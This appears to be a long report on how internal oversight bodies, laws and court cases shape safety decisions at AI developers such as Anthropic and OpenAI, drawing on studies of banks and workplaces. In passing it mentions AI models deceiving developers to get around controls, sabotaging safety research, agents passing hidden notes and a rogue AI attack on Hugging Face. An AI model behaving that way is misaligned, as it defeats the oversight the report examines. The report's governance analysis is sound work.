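| Pause the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limit employees' use of one frontier model | Testing was continuing, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Not disclosed |
| Delay pretraining of the next model | Alignment and security fell short of a new, higher standard | At least six weeks, from November to January |

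Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei wrote that "we" had made each of these decisions. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its board, the board's safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust demanded the pauses, approved them or only heard about them. Management probably took the lead, because company policy gives the chief executive and another officer the final decision on development plans.

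No figure for the cost of the pauses is public. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

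Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This does not prove that the pauses did no financial harm, because weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption may also have moved the price. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

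Some observers doubted that the delay to pretraining changed much. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public claim were false. The first commenter's question matters because a pause constrains a company only if it would otherwise have gone ahead. Answering it would require comparing the training schedule from before the decision with how Anthropic actually used its computers, and METR's embedded researchers are well placed to ask for information on both.

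A company that holds back a model may still use it internally. In August, Anthropic was using an unreleased model it called "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider who counted only cancelled or postponed launches would have missed this model.

Amodei announced one measure aimed at such internal use. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Two weeks is enough to run tests and stop something obviously dangerous, but it gives outsiders little time for a difficult investigation. METR, for example, published its assessment of Anthropic's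 research speed 85 days after the project began.

### Changing the rule

A company can also get rid of an objection by changing the rule behind it. An override applies to one case and leaves a record that someone overruled the body. Changing the rule may stop the same objection from ever coming up again, so nobody has to overrule it.

Anthropic made such a change in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from 2023. According to The Next Web, the policy originally centred on a pledge never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place, and the revised version commits Anthropic only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic's main reason was that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change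 by pointing to the rapid pace of AI development.

Mowshowitz complained that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* no longer had a gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic had dropped the arrangements for keeping itself physically able to pause. He feared that the company would be unprepared for a pause or would not even consider one. The pauses in November suggest that he was too pessimistic about Anthropic's willingness to consider pausing. But Anthropic chose those pauses, and his complaint that the policy no longer required them is still valid.

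According to Sharma, the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI creates anyway.

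An extra check makes sense here because any company in a race can use that argument, and its managers will be tempted to. But managers could avoid the check by presenting the argument as a minor part of the case. The rule would be stronger if the board's safety and risk committee decided how much the case depended on the argument. Sharma also asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

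The best defence of the revision is that in 2023, when the original rules were written, nobody knew exactly what the models of 2026 would be able to do or which safeguards would work. A company that kept every early rule would spend effort on dangers that had turned out to be minor and neglect new ones. Engineers revise safety standards all the time, and a framework that nobody is allowed to change would soon become useless.

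This is right as a general principle, but it only partly fits Anthropic's change. Dropping a safeguard is an ordinary correction when a company learns that the safeguard was unnecessary, but Anthropic's main reason was that competitors might not stop, a risk that was already obvious in 2023. Anthropic may have learned since then how fast the race would become and how little governments would do to slow it. That is new information about the disadvantages of keeping the promise, but it does not make the models any less dangerous.

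Companies can make it easier to tell whether they are loosening a rule to correct a mistake or to escape a constraint. They could apply the looser rule only to models whose training starts at least six months later, so that it cannot clear a project already under way that the old rule would block. They could also require the oversight body to agree to the change, and publish how their last ten major decisions would have come out under both versions. If the old rule would have blocked two of them and the new one none, readers could see what had changed. Without such steps, any penalty for breaking a published framework gives a company another reason to publish a looser one.

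OpenAI has the opposite problem, because its update of the Preparedness Framework is overdue. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. This was the first time OpenAI had applied the framework's highest threshold, and the framework's text was then 17 months old.

The old text still slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, but an outdated framework leaves staff to fill the gaps with their own judgement, and outsiders cannot see how they do it. The 2025 text also has an exception that partly resembles Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It is easier to hold a company to an exception written in advance, with conditions, than to a revision made under competitive pressure.

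### Does competition weaken oversight?

Competition was among the reasons for both Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's exception. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that this is a general pattern. Frimpong says ethics suppression occurs when ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions, because authority, time or priorities have shifted against it. The result is much the same as symbolic oversight, but the term draws attention to how a body can lose influence.

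The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong coded public documents about each company for its ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure it faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and how the influence of ethical oversight changed. All four companies had visible structures, but Frimpong found that these were often only advisory. When there was pressure to launch, they often had less influence and reviewers had less time. Even Microsoft, whose procedures were more established, seemed to be at risk.

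The method cannot show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been through public controversies over governance or ethics, so the sample was likely to contain both competition and weak oversight from the start. It included no companies under little competitive pressure for comparison. Frimpong acknowledges that one person did all the coding and interviewed nobody.

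Some of the evidence also fits the theory poorly. Google dismissed the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current race. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the risk. If both open conflict and its absence support the theory, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

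The pauses of 2026 count against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic held back models while competing fiercely with each other. They do not refute the claim itself, since Frimpong allows that some organisations keep strong ethical oversight under pressure, and neither company has disclosed whether an oversight body was responsible. A better test would follow one company over several years and compare how long its reviews took and how many conditions they imposed in the months before and after a rival's major launch.

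## How outside law strengthens or weakens internal oversight

When a company loosens a safety rule under competitive pressure, staff who object can often appeal only to the company's own promises. Law can give them more support by requiring the company to have an oversight body or to follow its published rules. It can also make directors personally liable, require the company to report to an outside authority and protect whistleblowers. An executive who would overrule a cautious committee may hesitate if the company's lawyers think the plan is illegal.

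Companies tend to respond to law by building whatever a court or regulator can most easily see, such as a policy or a committee. The law may then reward oversight that is only symbolic.

### What the new AI laws require inside a company

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Such risks are those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon or an autonomous cyberattack.

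California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use one extensively itself. The law does not require a committee, a veto or independent members, so an oversight body has only as much legal force as the company gives it in writing. If a company promises in its framework that it will not release any model without the committee's approval, releasing one anyway is a violation, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

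Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, tips and its own suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the basic design, in which companies choose their own practices and the government verifies them. But they think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

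The rules on staff reports may help oversight bodies most. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It must send the employee monthly updates and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to retaliation against them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

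These protections cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices agents leaving each other notes might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people with authority inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Communication with METR was part of the dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

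SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The category closest to the attack covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A near miss can therefore fall outside the reporting requirement, even though it is the best opportunity to learn that an oversight body is failing.

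New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main difference for oversight bodies is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, can make detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department could use these rules to specify what internal governance should include.

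The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed requirements for internal structure. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The safety chapter asks signatories to assign responsibilities much like those in the three lines model, plus a fourth, oversight by a board committee or other independent body. Everyone with one of these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

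| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | Describe the company's practices | Similar to California | Assign four responsibilities and resource them |
| Published framework | Must comply | Must comply | Must implement; regulators see the full version |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
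| Staff who report | Anonymous channel; ban on retaliation | General employment law | Ban on retaliation; yearly reminder of the policy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

A company can comply with a rule about who oversees risk without giving the overseers enough power or information to act. For EU purposes, OpenAI has given this oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. They could presumably keep a model off the European market, but OpenAI's framework does not explain what they would know about a dangerous test in California or how they could stop it.

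### Directors who fail to look

The AI laws mainly penalise companies. Delaware corporate law can also make directors liable, and it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are Delaware corporations.

Under *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company, directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about serious legal problems reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court said in 2006 that directors fail in this duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, as it can for carelessness. Shareholders usually lose these cases because an honest effort, even a poor one, is enough for a defence.

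In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim of failed oversight go ahead against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people had died in 2015 after eating its products, which were contaminated with listeria. The complaint alleged that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it, and that warnings managers received never reached the board. The directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, which was "mission critical" for a company with one product.

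A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee concentrated on financial risks. The complaint alleged that directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the main claim proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing because the directors were accused of wronging the company.

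Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The accident shows that a company can have the structure a court found missing and still make a basic safety mistake, though one accident does not prove that the committee was useless.

Model safety is probably as central to a company that sells only AI models as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that do not involve breaking the law. In 2022, one judge dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds after Russian hackers compromised its product. The board committee responsible for cybersecurity had allegedly not reported to the full board in the two years before the attack. The judge considered this poor oversight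 but not bad faith.

SB 53 could make it easier to win a similar claim against an AI developer's directors. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, so directors who knowingly allow this could no longer call it a mere business risk. If this inference from the earlier cases is right, a state penalty of $1 million could matter more as the basis for a shareholder lawsuit than as a fine.

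### The committee that regulators imposed on Facebook

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement, and required it to rebuild its internal oversight. The order, which lasts 20 years, addresses nearly every weakness discussed so far in this reference:

- An independent committee of directors oversees privacy. A separate independent committee nominates its members, and only a supermajority can remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg cannot do so alone.
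- Compliance officers run the privacy programme. The privacy committee approves their appointment, and only that committee can remove them.
- Staff must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document the result.
- An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, examines the programme every two years. The assessor reports to the privacy committee each quarter and may not rely mainly on what managers say.
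- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify compliance to the FTC. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate risks civil and criminal penalties.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook free to decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision. The order gave the privacy committee a secure position and good information, but no limit on the business model that it could enforce.

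In May 2023 the FTC reported that the assessor had identified many gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The agency accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the order and of misleading parents about a messaging app for children. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from minors' data and to stop it launching products until the assessor confirmed that the programme worked. Meta called this a "political stunt" and went to court to challenge the agency's power to change the order.

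These are allegations, but they support requiring assessors to gather their own evidence, because Meta's managers had certified that the company was complying. They give less reason for confidence in the programme's effect on products, and there is little public information about whether the privacy committee has ever stopped or changed a product.

The duty to review every change also creates a lot of work. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including privacy reviews. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. Automation may be sensible for trivial changes, but a company can meet the duty this way while examining very few changes closely.

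Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders over the privacy failures that led to the fine. The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so Zuckerberg did not give testimony that might have shown how the board had handled the earlier agreement.

### When courts accept the structure as the proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how legal duties can turn into symbols. US law prohibited discrimination at work from the 1960s, but did not specify in detail what employers had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another as good practice. Judges came to see these measures as the normal conduct of a responsible employer, and eventually as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this legal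 endogeneity, because organisations shape the meaning of the law meant to control them.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for three increasing levels of reliance on a structure such as a complaint procedure. A judge might mention the structure, treat it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or infer compliance from its presence without considering whether it worked. The researchers called the last of these deference.

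All three became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required judges to assess something about the organisation that they could not observe directly. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this approach law by allowing employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. An employee who stayed silent for fear of retaliation could therefore lose the case partly because the procedure existed.

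The study is good evidence of how judges reasoned but weaker evidence of how much harm their reasoning did, because the researchers could not observe whether each employer had discriminated, and most disputes never produce a written opinion. Some employers with complaint procedures presumably treated people better. The sample also ends in 1999 and covers one area of law.

Still, the conditions that encouraged deference also apply to AI. A judge can more easily confirm that a safety committee met four times than tell whether a developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. Courts can ask for more, as they did in *Marchand*, where the judges refused to treat compliance with food regulations as proof of board oversight. But they also criticised Blue Bell's board for having no committee, and a company's lawyers could conclude that the cheapest protection is to create one and keep good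 minutes.

### The governance inversion hypothesis

Edelman argues that law can encourage structures that do little. Frimpong (2026) goes further in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* and proposes that more regulation can reduce an organisation's control over its AI.

Frimpong describes four ways this might happen. Suppose a bank's lending software starts rejecting good applicants. Authority could be fragmented, with the legal, compliance, data and technology departments each responsible for part of the problem. The bank might have added symbolic structures, such as an ethics committee that cannot stop the software. Control might lie outside the bank, because only the vendor can change the model. Unclear powers and fear of liability could also cause paralysis, so the software keeps running while people work out who may switch it off.

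Each of these is plausible, and Frimpong suggests signs that researchers could look for, such as overlapping reporting lines and slow escalation. But the paper is conceptual and tests none of its six propositions on data. It relies on earlier theory and research, including work Frimpong co-wrote that found many AI governance roles were advisory and short of resources. That finding is evidence that such roles are weak, but it doesn't show that regulation weakened them.

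A test would have to separate the effects of regulation from those of complexity. Banks and hospitals are heavily regulated, but they also buy complicated AI from outside vendors, which could by itself cause them to lose control. One proposition, that inversion will occur where formal structures expand without a matching concentration of authority, is also close to true by definition, because weak authority is part of what Frimpong means by inversion. Researchers could instead compare how quickly similar organisations stop a faulty system before and after a new law applies to some of them.

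The hypothesis applies better to laws that add committees and reports without specifying who can stop the system than to regulation in general. Frimpong recommends giving oversight staff concentrated veto authority and technical access, and a law could require both. The Facebook order partly does this, since the chief executive cannot dismiss the compliance officers.

### OpenAI's binding framework

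Critics think OpenAI responded to SB 53's penalties by publishing a weaker framework.

The dispute began when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that the company appeared not to have done so. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

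OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

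The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the rule was clear as written. Calvin's criticism is strong because OpenAI was interpreting its own promise while it had a product to launch. Part of the company's defence, that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process", also resembles the reasoning that Edelman found in court opinions. Completing that process is relevant evidence, but the Safety Advisory Group's agreement does not establish whether the group read the rule correctly.

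California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, so it is impossible to tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's explanation.

On 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. Not For Private Gain called it "a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework", and some of the differences between the two are substantial.

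| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaching the most dangerous level | OpenAI stops further development until it has suitable safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable; no equivalent rule on development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them, when it considers this warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
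| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations; details left to the older framework |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Included, though the approach is "exploratory" |
| Changing the framework | OpenAI's leaders approve changes | Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight"; OpenAI publishes reasons within 30 days |

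The table also shows that the newer document is stronger in some respects. It covers an additional risk and gives the Safety and Security Committee a formal role in changing the rules, although the company presents changes to the committee for oversight rather than approval. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and its conduct partly supports this. In August it paused some training and testing when GPT-6 Astra approached the "Critical" level for hacking, which the older framework treats as a reason to stop development.

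Even so, the Midas Project would find its February complaint much harder to bring under the new framework, because a "High" cyber rating no longer triggers a specific set of misalignment safeguards. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations that it adapts to the model, and a company can nearly always argue that what it did was appropriate.

The critics have shown that some of OpenAI's more specific commitments now lie outside the document that California can directly enforce, but not that fear of punishment was the reason. The framework came three months after the complaint, but also two months before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers under the AI Act. OpenAI wrote it for both the California and EU rules. Companies also commonly separate legal duties from voluntary policies.

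California's penalty is small enough to make the simplest version of the critics' theory less likely. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue. Avoiding it is hardly worth a public dispute over a weaker framework. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $600 million, and a finding that it broke the law could also help people suing it. Those risks give its lawyers better reasons to prefer cautious wording.

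The older Preparedness Framework also keeps some legal force. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the Attorney General could still sue. But proving that a statement was misleading is harder than proving that a company skipped a step its binding framework required.

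The case gives little support to the inversion hypothesis. OpenAI's structure has grown more complicated, since it now has two frameworks and, for EU purposes, a second board with oversight duties. However, the staff who let the hacking evaluations continue in June and restarted them in July misunderstood the danger, and the published accounts do not suggest that legal procedures slowed them down or left them unsure who was in charge. OpenAI has since added monitoring and automatic pauses, which increase its control. The incident seems to have prompted these changes more than any law did.

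A legal minimum would limit the incentive to write weak frameworks. Lawmakers could require every large developer to have a named body that can stop releases and dangerous tests, and could have outsiders check whether the body uses that power. Companies could still adopt stricter rules, but they could not avoid the minimum by publishing vaguer ones. Specific requirements may become outdated quickly, so letting a regulator update them, as New York does, could work better than writing them into a statute. The choice matters nationally because OpenAI has proposed writing California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

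OpenAI asked California in August for stricter rules, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. It wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test models. This would close one of the gaps that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, pointed out that expensive requirements could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

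California, meanwhile, is using powers that do not depend on what OpenAI chose to publish. In late September the Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena in a formal investigation of the incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators could use such powers to ask for the Safety and Security Committee's minutes and the messages it received before the attack. Members of an oversight body who know that the state may read their records have a stronger reason to ask questions and write down their objections, but also to word them with legal risk in mind.

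## What studies show about which structures change outcomes

Laws that require a company to set up a committee or appoint a risk officer are based on the assumption that these structures change what the company does. Few researchers have tested this assumption for AI, so a lot of the evidence comes from banks and from efforts to diversify workplaces. Some studies measure an outcome, such as a bank's losses or whether a research team altered its project. Others only count structures, which shows how common they are but not whether they work.

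### The selection problem

Organisations choose most of their own structures, and the ones that choose strong oversight may already be more careful. Suppose that 100 companies use AI and half of them are careful. Each year, 2% of the careful companies and 10% of the careless ones have a serious accident. Four in five careful companies and one in five careless ones set up an oversight committee. The committees have no effect, but the 50 companies with one have an accident rate of 3.6%, and the 50 without one have a rate of 8.4%. Someone who compared the two groups could conclude that committees more than halve the risk.

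Selection can also make oversight look harmful. Boeing created its board committee on aerospace safety after two fatal crashes, so a survey of aircraft makers that year would have shown a correlation between such committees and accidents.

Researchers can partly control for differences between organisations by following the same organisation before and after it changes its structure. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as a cautious culture. They can also study organisations that changed only because a law forced them to. Randomly assigning oversight committees would be better still, but few companies would agree to it.

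### Banks that chose strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of each bank's risk function from six facts in its public filings:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
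- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% across the whole sample.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not unusual difference, had about 11% less tail risk. The selection problem could affect this comparison between banks, so Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. They found that an increase of the same size in the index went with 13% less tail risk the following year.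 In an average year, that would reduce the typical loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

There is good evidence that banks differ in lasting ways. Those with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests they learned little from the crisis.

Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for its lasting culture but not for changes in its attitude to risk. If a new chief executive cut back risky trading and promoted the risk officer in the same year, the cuts would appear to result from the promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli used further statistical tests to separate the two explanations. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not account for the whole result, but acknowledged that the two are very hard to tell apart.

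By 2008 every bank in the index's sample had a chief risk officer, at least under a broad definition of the job, so having one no longer distinguished the banks. They still differed in the officer's rank and pay, and in how experienced and active the board's committee was, so these may be the features that matter.

### Banks that the law forced to act

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, came closer to an experiment. It led to rules requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add one of these with banks that already had it. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

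Risk fell in both groups after the law, but it did not fall further in the banks that had to set up a committee. The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold and found no clear difference. The banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer seemed to become riskier, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the version of the study published in 2024, reached the same overall conclusion.

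The study's main weakness is that only 14 banks had to add a committee and only four had to appoint a risk officer, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison may also have understated the benefit of the new committees, because risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had one and so had further to fall afterwards.

Stulz and Tompkins also found that setting up a board risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. Their theory gives no reason to expect a reduction, because a bank makes money by taking risks and a good committee may help it take the right ones. Similarly, an AI developer's committee could approve a release it would otherwise have delayed if it understood the model better.

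These results are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli because the Dodd-Frank studies tested whether having a risk function makes a difference, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the function was. Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise earlier research with similar findings. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters concluded that the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

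Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks increased their holdings of risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. The finding is a reason for caution about oversight bodies that have a title but little influence, because they could be worse than having none.

### Assigned responsibility or training

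Companies have also spent decades trying to make their managers more diverse, a goal that, like AI safety, competes with daily business. Some put a person or group in charge of it, while others try to change everyone's behaviour through training. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared these approaches in 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined the workforce figures that employers must report to the government each year with a survey of when each workplace adopted each programme.

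The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme, controlling for the other programmes and for many features of the workplace and its labour market.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan, with yearly goals and a responsible officer | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
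| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

Of these, only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. The percentages can make the gains sound larger than they were, because some groups started from a very low base. For example, after an average workplace set up a committee, the share of its managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

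Training and ratings worked somewhat better, mainly for white women, where someone was also responsible for the goal. So training may be of some use, but it seems to need someone to follow it up.

To address selection, the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point. They also checked whether an unseen event in the years before adoption, such as a threatened lawsuit, could have caused both the programme and the change in managers. The main findings held in these checks. The researchers still could not rule out that some employers became more committed and set up a committee at the same time. The data also had a single category for nearly all managers, so the gains may have been mostly in junior management.

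The study also suggests that inspecting employers mattered more than making them subject to rules. Signing a government contract, which made an employer subject to federal affirmative action rules, had no direct benefit. But after a federal compliance review, in which officials examined the employer's practices, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men.

For AI, this is fairly good evidence for making a named person or group responsible for a danger before paying for ethics training for everyone. It offers little evidence about vetoes, because the researchers recorded whether a committee existed but not what it could block. The committees also had a simple number that showed each year whether they were succeeding, which most AI oversight bodies lack.

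### Internal audit and the three lines model

The three lines model for dividing up risk work is widely used. In 2015 Huibers reported a survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organisation followed the model. In a 2021 survey by Bantleon and colleagues, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said the same. But there seems to be no good study of whether organisations that use the model have fewer or smaller losses. One difficulty is that companies apply it so differently that it is hard to say what a study would be testing.

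There is more research on internal audit alone. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared business units that had been audited with units in the same company that had not. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company rules out differences between companies as an explanation. However, the sample is small, and the outcome is what managers believed, so an audit might have reassured them without reducing risk. Auditors may also pick the units with the most obvious problems, which have the most room to improve. Other studies have linked internal audit with stronger financial controls and better detection of fraud, but the skills involved may not carry over to checking tests of AI models.

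### How often review changes AI projects

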